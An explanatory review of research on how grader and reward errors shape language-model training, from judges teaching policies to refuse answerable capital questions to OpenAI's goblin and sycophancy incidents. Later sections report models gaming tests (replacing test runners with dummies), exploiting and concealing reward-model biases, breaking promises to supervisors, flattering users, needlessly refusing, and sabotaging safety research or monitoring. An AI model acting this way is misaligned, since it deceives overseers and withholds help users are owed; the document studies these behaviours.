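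Yue and Vance tested how far each type of judge error carries over to other questions. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know" for half the reward of an accepted answer. The questions came from PopQA, NQ-open and TriviaQA. The runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

The graders included the answer key and five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that did not see the correct answer. Two other graders had more knowledge than these judges: Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, and Qwen3.5-9B, one of the five, with the correct answer added to its prompt. Yue and Vance also built artificial graders whose errors they placed by hand.

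They had a practical reason to make the judges strict. After training with the Qwen judge at its default cut of 0.5, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key, because it had never learned to abstain. But strictness has a cost that no judge can avoid. If a share ρ of the policy's answers is right and the grader accepts only a share A of all answers, it must reject at least

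$$\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{A}{\rho}\right)$$

of the right ones. Llama's answers to the PopQA training questions were right 83 per cent of the time, so any grader that accepts 35 per cent of them must reject about 58 per cent of the right ones. The judge's bias determines which ones it rejects.

### Single answers

The policies memorised wrong answers that their judge rewarded. On training questions, the judge that had trained a policy accepted that policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9 per cent of the effect carried over.

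An artificial grader whose errors followed no pattern gave a similar result. It rewarded a fixed 35 per cent of all wrong answers, chosen by a formula that scrambles the text of the question and answer. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83 to 85 per cent of its wrong answers on training questions, but only 35 to 36 per cent on new ones, the chance rate. Memorisation also required repetition. The share of wrong answers that earned a reward rose when training repeated the same questions, while extra training steps without more repetition had little effect.

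A knowledgeable grader's correct verdicts might carry over to new questions by teaching the policy which of its own answers to trust. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where the fewest answers agree, with the number of abstentions set to match the trained policy's. The table gives results per 100 new questions, with true reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

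| Grader | Wrong answers turned right | Right answers turned wrong | True reward compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen judge shown the correct answer | 1.9 | 1.1 | +1.0 |
| Policy's own vote | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.4 |

None of the knowledgeable graders clearly beat the rule, since the intervals for the two positive differences include zero. The last row is a control in which the grader has no knowledge beyond the policy's own answers. Compared with this control, the grader's knowledge added 0.4 to 1.2 points in changed answers, or about one corrected answer per hundred questions. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and that the policy must rely on its own confidence when it answers new questions without the grader.

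Training did save computation, because the policy could now do in a single attempt roughly what the rule needed 32 samples to do.

### The form of an answer

In all eight runs with a grader that usually accepted wrong answers of five words or more, the policy's shift towards answers of that length carried over to new questions. The effect was about 67 per cent as large on new questions as on training questions.

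A judge's preference about the form of answers can also help. After training with the OLMo-2-13B judge, Llama answered NQ-open questions in full sentences, about twice as long as before. Of the questions it had previously got wrong and now answered, it got 34 to 37 per cent right, compared with 12 per cent after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance read 14 of these answers. Most corrected a year or a place within a full sentence, though a few passed the audit on a generous reading.

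In the most extreme case, a smaller policy trained without a KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge rewarded.

### A lost category

Among the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12. Yue and Vance then tested the trained policy on the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama had answered correctly for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer for 98 per cent of those 187 former states, but only 1 per cent of the present-day ones.

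The other judges caused similar losses. At the 35 per cent cut, Llama policies trained with any of four judges refused 89 to 98 per cent of the questions about former capitals that they had previously been able to answer, and Qwen policies refused 53 to 82 per cent. When random rejections led to equally frequent abstention, Llama lost about 50 per cent of these answers and Qwen 19 per cent, so strictness explains only part of the loss.

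To find the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on the 12 correct answers. Each figure in the table is an average of two runs.

| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Former capitals Llama refuses | Former capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
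| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many of Llama's answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5 per cent of the questions about former capitals when the grader accepted the 12 answers and 90 per cent when it rejected all 12. Each figure is an average of three runs. The lowest refusal rate in any run with the answers rejected was 79 per cent, and the highest with them accepted was 13 per cent. Overall, Llama abstained on 6 to 8 per cent of questions in both conditions.

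Llama policies trained with the strict Qwen judge could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in the output, the policies gave the right answer for 94 per cent of them. In a separate check on TriviaQA, the Qwen judge could itself answer 67 to 81 per cent of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer, so lack of knowledge was not the main cause of these rejections. The judge had rated many of the rejected answers as probably correct, but the cut-off required near certainty.

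### Why a partial doubt becomes a refusal

At the 35 per cent cut, the four judges accepted 13 to 45 per cent of correct answers about former states and 54 to 92 per cent of correct answers about present-day ones. A simple calculation suggests how this difference could lead the trained policy to refuse almost all questions of one kind and almost none of the other. The calculation is an illustration, not a result from the preprint.

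Suppose the policy can tell which kind of state a question is about but not which individual answers the judge will accept. A right answer then earns more on average than the 0.5 for "I don't know" only if the judge accepts more than half of the right answers about that kind of state. A small difference in acceptance rates can therefore lead to opposite behaviour on the two kinds of question. If the judge accepts 45 per cent of right answers about former states and 54 per cent of those about present-day states, the best strategy is to refuse every question about former states and answer every question about present-day ones.

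The policies became more extreme than their judges in this way. For example, the OLMo judge rejected 84 per cent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day ones. The policy it trained refused 89 per cent for former states and 5 per cent for present-day ones. Llama policies also refused 62 to 95 per cent of the former capitals that their judge would have accepted.

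However, the calculation does not predict exactly where refusal begins. When the fixed grader rejected 4 of the 12 correct answers and accepted the rest, Llama still refused 85 per cent of the new capitals. One possible reason is that Llama did not answer the other five former-state questions correctly, in which case only 8 of the 17 questions, just under half, would reward its usual answer. Conversely, a less strict version of the Qwen judge rejected 59 per cent of the Qwen policy's former capitals, but the policy refused only 15 per cent. Yue and Vance report that a rule based on expected reward, without fitted constants, failed to explain the differences between judges.

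### Why ordinary monitoring misses the loss

Developers who track only overall accuracy and abstention would probably not notice that a policy had stopped answering one category of questions. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered correctly, and policies trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same abstention rate. The strict judges mainly changed which questions the policies refused.

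A vote among several judges did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same right answers. On PopQA, at least two of the other three judges also rejected 76 to 88 per cent of the right answers that any one judge rejected. Yue and Vance trained policies with a majority vote of five judges, which again accepted 35 per cent of answers. The vote separated right from wrong answers better than any single judge, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers. After training, Llama refused to name 95 per cent of the former capitals it could name before training, and Qwen 85 per cent. A less strict vote would have rejected only two or four of the 12 answers, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

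Errors in the answer key can also teach a policy to abstain. The NQ-open key rejects over a third of right answers across all kinds of question, and Llama trained with it learned to abstain on 70 per cent of new questions. In four of six Qwen runs, the final policy answered "I don't know" to everything. These four policies had also lost knowledge, unlike those that refused questions about former capitals. When forced to answer, they were right on 4 per cent of new questions, down from 26 per cent before training.

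Yue and Vance recommend running the judge, before training starts, on answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, and counting its rejections by kind of question. This count can miss errors confined to a narrow group of questions. The capital questions as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds, because most of them were about familiar countries.

### How general the result is

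Former capitals were an extreme case. The table compares several errors by the share of their effect on training questions that reached new ones.

| Error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers chosen by a scrambling formula | 0.01 |
| Rejecting right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| A strict judge's own rejections | 0.17–0.27 |
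| Accepting wrong answers that all judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepting long answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting right answers on recognisable kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

Judge errors that follow a recognisable pattern carry over more than those that do not, whether they are false accepts or false rejects. Yue and Vance tested whether false rejects carry over more because they are more predictable, and found no clear difference. Wrong answers that all the judges accept also carry over fairly well, and the judges' shared preferences about form and kind of question account for half to two thirds of this effect.

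Llama policies trained with strict judges also lost answers in a second category, new PopQA questions of the form "In what country is X?". They refused to give 83 per cent of the answers they had been sure of, compared with 42 per cent after training with random rejections and 3 per cent with the answer key. At the more lenient cut matched to the answer key, the judges caused no extra refusals on these questions. Two of the four judges did cause extra refusals on former capitals at that cut, although the refusal rate in single runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10 to 68 per cent.

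All of this evidence comes from short factual questions and small policies. Both categories are from PopQA, and Yue and Vance wrote the list of former states after noticing the rejections in the training data. Training with LoRA and a KL penalty limited how much else could change. Another 446 runs with three smaller policies mostly gave the same pattern, but with weaker effects.

Yue and Vance tried to extend the work to requests that a model might refuse for safety reasons. Two untrained policies answered 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, and two judges scored the answers. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so the task could not test the mechanism, and Yue and Vance did not train a policy on it. It is therefore still unknown whether a judge can make a policy stop answering a category of open-ended requests.

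### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Several other studies find that random errors do less damage than errors with a pattern. Suppose a grader accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f, so the average benefit of being right is

$$J = 1 - f - m$$

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers (f = 0.2) and rejects 30% of right ones (m = 0.3), right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.5, half of what a perfect grader would give. The preprint *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training under such errors and predicts that the policy learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. While J is positive, errors mainly affect how long learning takes. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors confirmed the boundary at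 zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a preprint that surveys 58 studies, describes how much random error a policy can tolerate. In one experiment, flipping the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions reduced Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, only from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where J is still 0.4, so the formula omits something about the policy. When training is short or includes a KL penalty, random errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning.

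In the preprint *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Every training step used new problems, so a policy could not benefit from memorising individual answers.

When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to begin with it and then usually solved the problem. Its accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi, because nearly every answer earned the reward. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. A policy trained with a perfect checker reached 85.6 per cent.

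To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a rewarded pattern t. If S_t is the set of answers that contain the pattern and A* is the GRPO advantage each answer would have with a perfect checker, then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

C(t) is negative when answers with the pattern are usually worse than average. Rewarding a common pattern whose C(t) was negative led to collapse, and rewarding one whose C(t) was positive usually stopped improvement early. Rare patterns with a negative C(t) tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. The overall error rate was a poor guide to how much harm a checker did. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, although the second checker made fewer mistakes at the start.

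False rejects had milder effects in these experiments. When the checker rejected a common mathematical format, the policy stopped using it and eventually caught up. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

These results seem to conflict with the lost capitals because the two tasks give the policy different ways to avoid a rejection. A policy can change the format or language of a right answer and still earn the reward. If a question concerns a former state, the policy can avoid a rejection only by saying "I don't know", which Yue and Vance reward. Egashira and colleagues, whose task did not reward abstaining, note that a policy receives no useful signal in a domain where the checker rejects everything, so it cannot improve there.

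Ordinary answer checkers also systematically reject some correct answers. *TinyV* (2025), a preprint on mathematical reasoning, found that correcting these errors improved final performance and sped up learning. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5 per cent of the 226,000 rejected answers in its audit were correct, and that most of the errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation. Adding a small model to reconsider rejected answers raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. The false rejections therefore lowered accuracy as well as slowing learning, at least within the length of those runs.

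The studies of false accepts in Gupta and Joshi's survey differ mainly in whether the policy could exploit the error. Incomplete tests for programming tasks raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2, and the undeserved rewards did not grow over 800 steps. But LLM judges that accept empty or generic text have caused several policies to write such text whatever the question.

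Errors about single answers can still reduce accuracy, even if they don't carry over to other questions. In another study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced a tenth of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Each wrong reference answer also removes a correct reward that the policy might have learned from.

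### When random rewards seem to work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) improved a model's accuracy by training it with completely random rewards. This appears to be an exception to the idea that errors reduce the benefit of being right, which implies that a random reward should teach the policy nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 per cent, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when they rewarded only a particular set of wrong answers.

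The gains depended on the policy and the test. Llama and OLMo policies improved little or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data was collected, rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, much less than the gain from rewards based on correct answers.

Shao, Li and colleagues point to the policy's existing tendency to write Python code, which it could not run. Code appeared in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 per cent. If both accuracies stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65 to 90 per cent would increase overall accuracy from about 49 to 58 per cent, and a share of 100 per cent would raise it only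 to 60.9. More frequent code can therefore explain at most about 11 points of the 21-point gain, unless the code itself also improved.

In a revised version of the paper, Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the change to GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose the rule stops rewarding increases of more than 20 per cent in a token's probability. A token at 0.9 can never reach this limit, because it would need a probability of 1.08, while a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Random increases are therefore limited for rare tokens but not for common ones, which can strengthen the model's existing tendencies. In the revised abstract, they acknowledge that the gains do not reflect improved capability.

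Other researchers suspect that the policy had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found that the same rewards helped Llama little or even harmed it. The main evidence, which Gupta and Joshi cite, is that the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, whereas Llama could reconstruct 3.8 per cent. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

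*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined a policy after such training and also found signs of memorised answers on MATH-500. On LiveMathBench, which showed no such signs, accuracy improved only slightly. The policy improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had mainly learned the expected answer format.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions both explanations. It links the effects of random rewards to changes in how concentrated the policy's probabilities are, and notes that contamination has been observed only on some test sets. It adds that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, so a different prompt can substantially change the starting accuracy from which gains are measured. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also object to the baselines, arguing that if training has improved a model's reasoning,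 the trained model should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

A newer account, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), proposes that random rewards help only if the starting model can already produce useful behaviour from its input. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 model received random tokens instead of maths problems, and random rewards for its answers. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

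None of these explanations requires the reward to contain information about the answers, so they fit the finding that training mostly strengthens what the policy can already do. They also weaken the evidence for some judges, because a gain on a Qwen mathematics model does not show that the judge's rewards were informative. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Cheng and colleagues also used Qwen models to measure gains from PRMs, though their comparisons between rewards on the same policy are stronger evidence than the gains over the untrained policy.

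### The policy's own vote as the grader

Because so little of a grader's knowledge carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance tested a grader with no knowledge of its own. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The method doesn't need a judge, but it does require generating 24,000 short answers once.

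Across six combinations of policy and dataset, training on the policy's own vote gave an average of 0.2 points less true reward on new questions than training on the answer key (95 per cent interval −1.1 to +0.7). The policies also kept most of the former capitals they had known, with Llama refusing 11 per cent of them and Qwen 9 per cent. Training with better-informed graders still gave higher reward than training on that vote, by 2.0 points on average with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 3.1 points with the Qwen judge shown the correct answer.

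The method failed for Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points below the answer key. This policy often repeated the same wrong answer. When 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed, the shared answer was right only 47 per cent of the time, so the vote rewarded more wrong answers than right ones. The trained policy abstained on only 12 per cent of new questions. Raising the threshold to 27 matching samples removed the deficit in two runs, but choosing that threshold required knowing how often the policy was right. An estimate of the threshold from 100 labelled questions had a plausible range of 15 to 31 samples.

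In longer training on reasoning problems, a policy's own vote can also become less reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the accuracy of majority-vote rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance saw no collapse in any of their 18 runs with this cut, but they fixed the votes before training, stopped after 120 steps and rewarded abstention, so their result may not hold for longer runs like Gupta and Joshi's.

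## How rewarded habits spread to other settings and other models

The experiments with trivia and arithmetic tested each policy soon after training, on tasks much like its training tasks. A commercial model also handles requests very different from those it trained on, and its developer may use its answers to train the next model. A rewarded habit can therefore reach users who never chose the setting in which it was rewarded, and can pass to later models whose answers the original judge never scored. Most of the evidence for this spread comes from companies' own investigations and from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

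### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", to a reward for style. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words several times asked for them to be included. "Goblin" had become 175 per cent more frequent since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 per cent.

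The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with this personality as without it.

The instructions alone might explain the difference, since playful, nerdy writing may well mention goblins. OpenAI therefore took answers from reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with these words higher than answers without them in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

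OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. During training, though, the words became more frequent by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. A simple calculation, which is not from OpenAI, shows how this could happen. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding δ to the score of one word changes its probability from p to p′, where

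$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If training adds the same δ for every prompt, the word's odds always grow by the same factor. If that factor is 2, the word's chance of coming next rises from 8 to 14.8 per cent under the Nerdy instructions, and from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent without them. The spread also fits Yue and Vance's controlled experiment, in which a rewarded form of answer carried over to new questions.

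Habits can also spread from one model to the next through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. When the reward favours playful answers that happen to contain the word "goblin", the policy produces more of them. Developers then use some of these outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the model trained on them uses the word even more readily. This spread doesn't require the reward to generalise, because imitation copies a habit along with everything else in the text. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with overused mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

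OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress them.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the reward favoured the creature words and that the habit appeared outside the Nerdy setting, but weaker evidence that the reward caused the spread. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, which would be the direct test. It found the reward by looking for signals that favoured these words, and another signal or shared training data could have made them more common both with and without the Nerdy instructions. The 76.2 per cent figure is the share of datasets in which the words had an advantage,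 and doesn't measure how large that advantage was.

The two routes are also hard to separate in GPT-5.5. Because its training began before OpenAI identified the problem, the model may have learned the habit from reused answers, the same reward, or both. OpenAI describes the evidence for transfer from the Nerdy training as suggestive.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, a more serious bias had reached OpenAI's users. An update to GPT-4o, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

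OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Its later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update introduced an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and audits have found the same preference in reward models. OpenAI believes that the added reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

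Adding a reward can reverse a policy's behaviour even if the original reward stays in place. If the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a plain one and the user signal scores it 0.5 above, the difference in total reward is

$$\Delta R = -0.3\,w_{\text{main}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{user}}$$

where the two w are the weights of the signals. Flattery earns more once the user signal has over 60 per cent of the main signal's weight. At 50 per cent, training would still favour the plain answer slightly, and at 70 per cent it would favour flattery by the same margin. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how several changes that each looked beneficial could have crossed such a threshold together.

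OpenAI released the model after its offline evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. OpenAI measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one probably had the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users.

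The post-mortem calls its explanation an early assessment and, like the goblin account, does not report training a version without the suspected reward. It also reports that user memory, which lets the model draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode supports the view that a biased reward can change how a deployed model behaves towards many kinds of user. It is weaker evidence of transfer than the goblin case because people rate ChatGPT's answers on all subjects, so the reward may have directly favoured flattery on most of them.

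### Exploiting biases that earned no reward in training

In both cases the policy produced more of something its rewards had favoured. A policy might also learn a more general rule, to find out what the grader rewards and supply it. It could then exploit biases it had never exploited during training.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with this objective in 2025 and had four teams try to discover what it was pursuing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues replicated this model using the open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They first trained Llama on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate and penalise health advice that recommends seeing a doctor.

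Next, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt. For some of the samples, they instructed the model to maximise the reward model's score and made it begin by planning how to exploit the biases. An LLM classifier then counted how many of the biases relevant to the topic each answer had exploited. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the two answers with the highest counts to the two with the lowest. This stage covered 46 of the biases. They held out five others by removing every example in which the classifier found one of them or an opportunity to exploit one. Finally, they trained the model to conceal its objective.

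In a test with 100 prompts for each of ten biases, the model exploited both the practised and held-out biases more often after the preference training. The documents given to the model described the five held-out biases, but it had never earned a reward for exploiting them. The training had therefore taught it to use what it had learned about reward models, at least for biases similar to those it had practised.

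The transfer depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues only fine-tuned the model on the high-scoring answers, it exploited the practised biases more often than before and the held-out ones less often. They suspect that the filter had missed some opportunities to exploit the held-out biases, and that imitating answers that didn't exploit them taught the model not to do so either. Preference training would not teach this, because neither of the two answers it compares exploits the held-out bias.

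Transfer to new biases was weak. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which described a further preference of reward models, such as for bullet points. They asked about one of the other articles and checked whether the answer followed the preference. As a control, they attributed the same preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. For the Llama model, the extra effect of attributing the preference to a reward model rather than to someone else grew only slightly during training, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For Anthropic's original model, it grew by 11 percentage points.

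These experiments show that a language model can learn a general strategy of this kind and conceal it from simple questioning. They do not measure how often ordinary training produces such an objective, because the researchers wrote the documents about the biases, used explicit instructions to elicit the exploitation and selected the answers that exploited the biases most.

### Measuring reward-seeking

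In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a preprint from OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in a real training run. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader to tell the two apart.

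Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and papers written as though a claim about a new preference were true. Stating the preference in the prompt would not work well, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should choose the users' preference because graders would reward that choice.

Describing only the grader's preference caused another problem. If a model starts writing list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) after learning that the grader likes them, it may have inferred that users like them too. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favours comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

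They therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a certain feature while the other authority prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share R₁ of the first copy's answers and a share R₂ of the second copy's, the gap in favour of the grader is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

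The gap is positive if the model follows the grader rather than the other authority. It is measured in log-odds because a difference in percentages would understate changes to a feature that is already very common or very rare. The other authorities were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model.

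The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. They used three coding style choices as neutral features: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether the program catches errors or stops when one occurs. They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint to test every feature with every pair of authorities in both directions.

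The grader's lead over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's lead was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on two other evaluations.

A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column is the difference between the two percentages.

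| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time. In a second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap between these two conditions was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

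To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers suggest that this version had learned its role least well and that the original model already favoured the grader.

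They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 to 15 points. Learning to exploit a grader made these models more responsive to a grader's preferences on a matter of style unrelated to cheating.

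It is unclear whether the late o3 checkpoints sought reward more or only learned more from the documents. The small changes in the other gaps do not settle this. If a model learned more from the documents, a constant preference for the grader would look stronger, but no gap would appear between users and leadership if the model had no preference between them. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately and found that none adequately accounted for the trend. They cannot rule out subtler differences between the sets of documents, and on some tasks the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them.

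The results also come from one training run, mostly concern programming, and describe checkpoints rather than the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents described an automated code grader, so a policy could be more or less sensitive to the biases of an LLM judge. If it is similarly sensitive, the audits described earlier would underestimate the problem, because a reward-seeking policy that has read about a judge's bias could start to exploit it without first finding it by trial and error.

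### From exploitation to wider misalignment

Some researchers fear that a model that learns to cheat its grader will also begin to behave badly where it has nothing to gain. The strongest evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model further on ordinary pretraining text mixed with 1 per cent synthetic documents about ways to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments. One way is to exit a program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appear to have passed. At this point the model cheated in fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts and did no worse than the original on tests of misalignment.

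Reinforcement learning in the vulnerable environments then taught the model to cheat pervasively. It also sabotaged safety research, interfered with monitoring, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, learning to cheat led to less of this other misbehaviour. What a model learns from an exploit therefore seems to depend partly on whether using it appears to break the rules.

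Other groups have found less misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute with open models. Those models cheated consistently but became more broadly misaligned only in some runs, with misalignment scores of about 4 to 12 per cent in the clearest cases.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 in coding environments that offered many ways to cheat. They gave the models no documents about the exploits, which the models had to discover on their own. In one environment, the researchers had varied the tests so that no single trick would always work, but gpt-oss-120b learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing this.

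Both models also cheated more in new environments, including a chess task. They cheated successfully where the task resembled their training or the scoring method was obvious. Elsewhere they often tried one exploit and gave up. On six of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests of misalignment, both models' scores stayed at about zero. The exception was a test of interfering with monitoring, which Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training too. A prompt added during training that condemned cheating as a sign of a broken model reduced the cheating only briefly, and it did not produce wider misalignment either.

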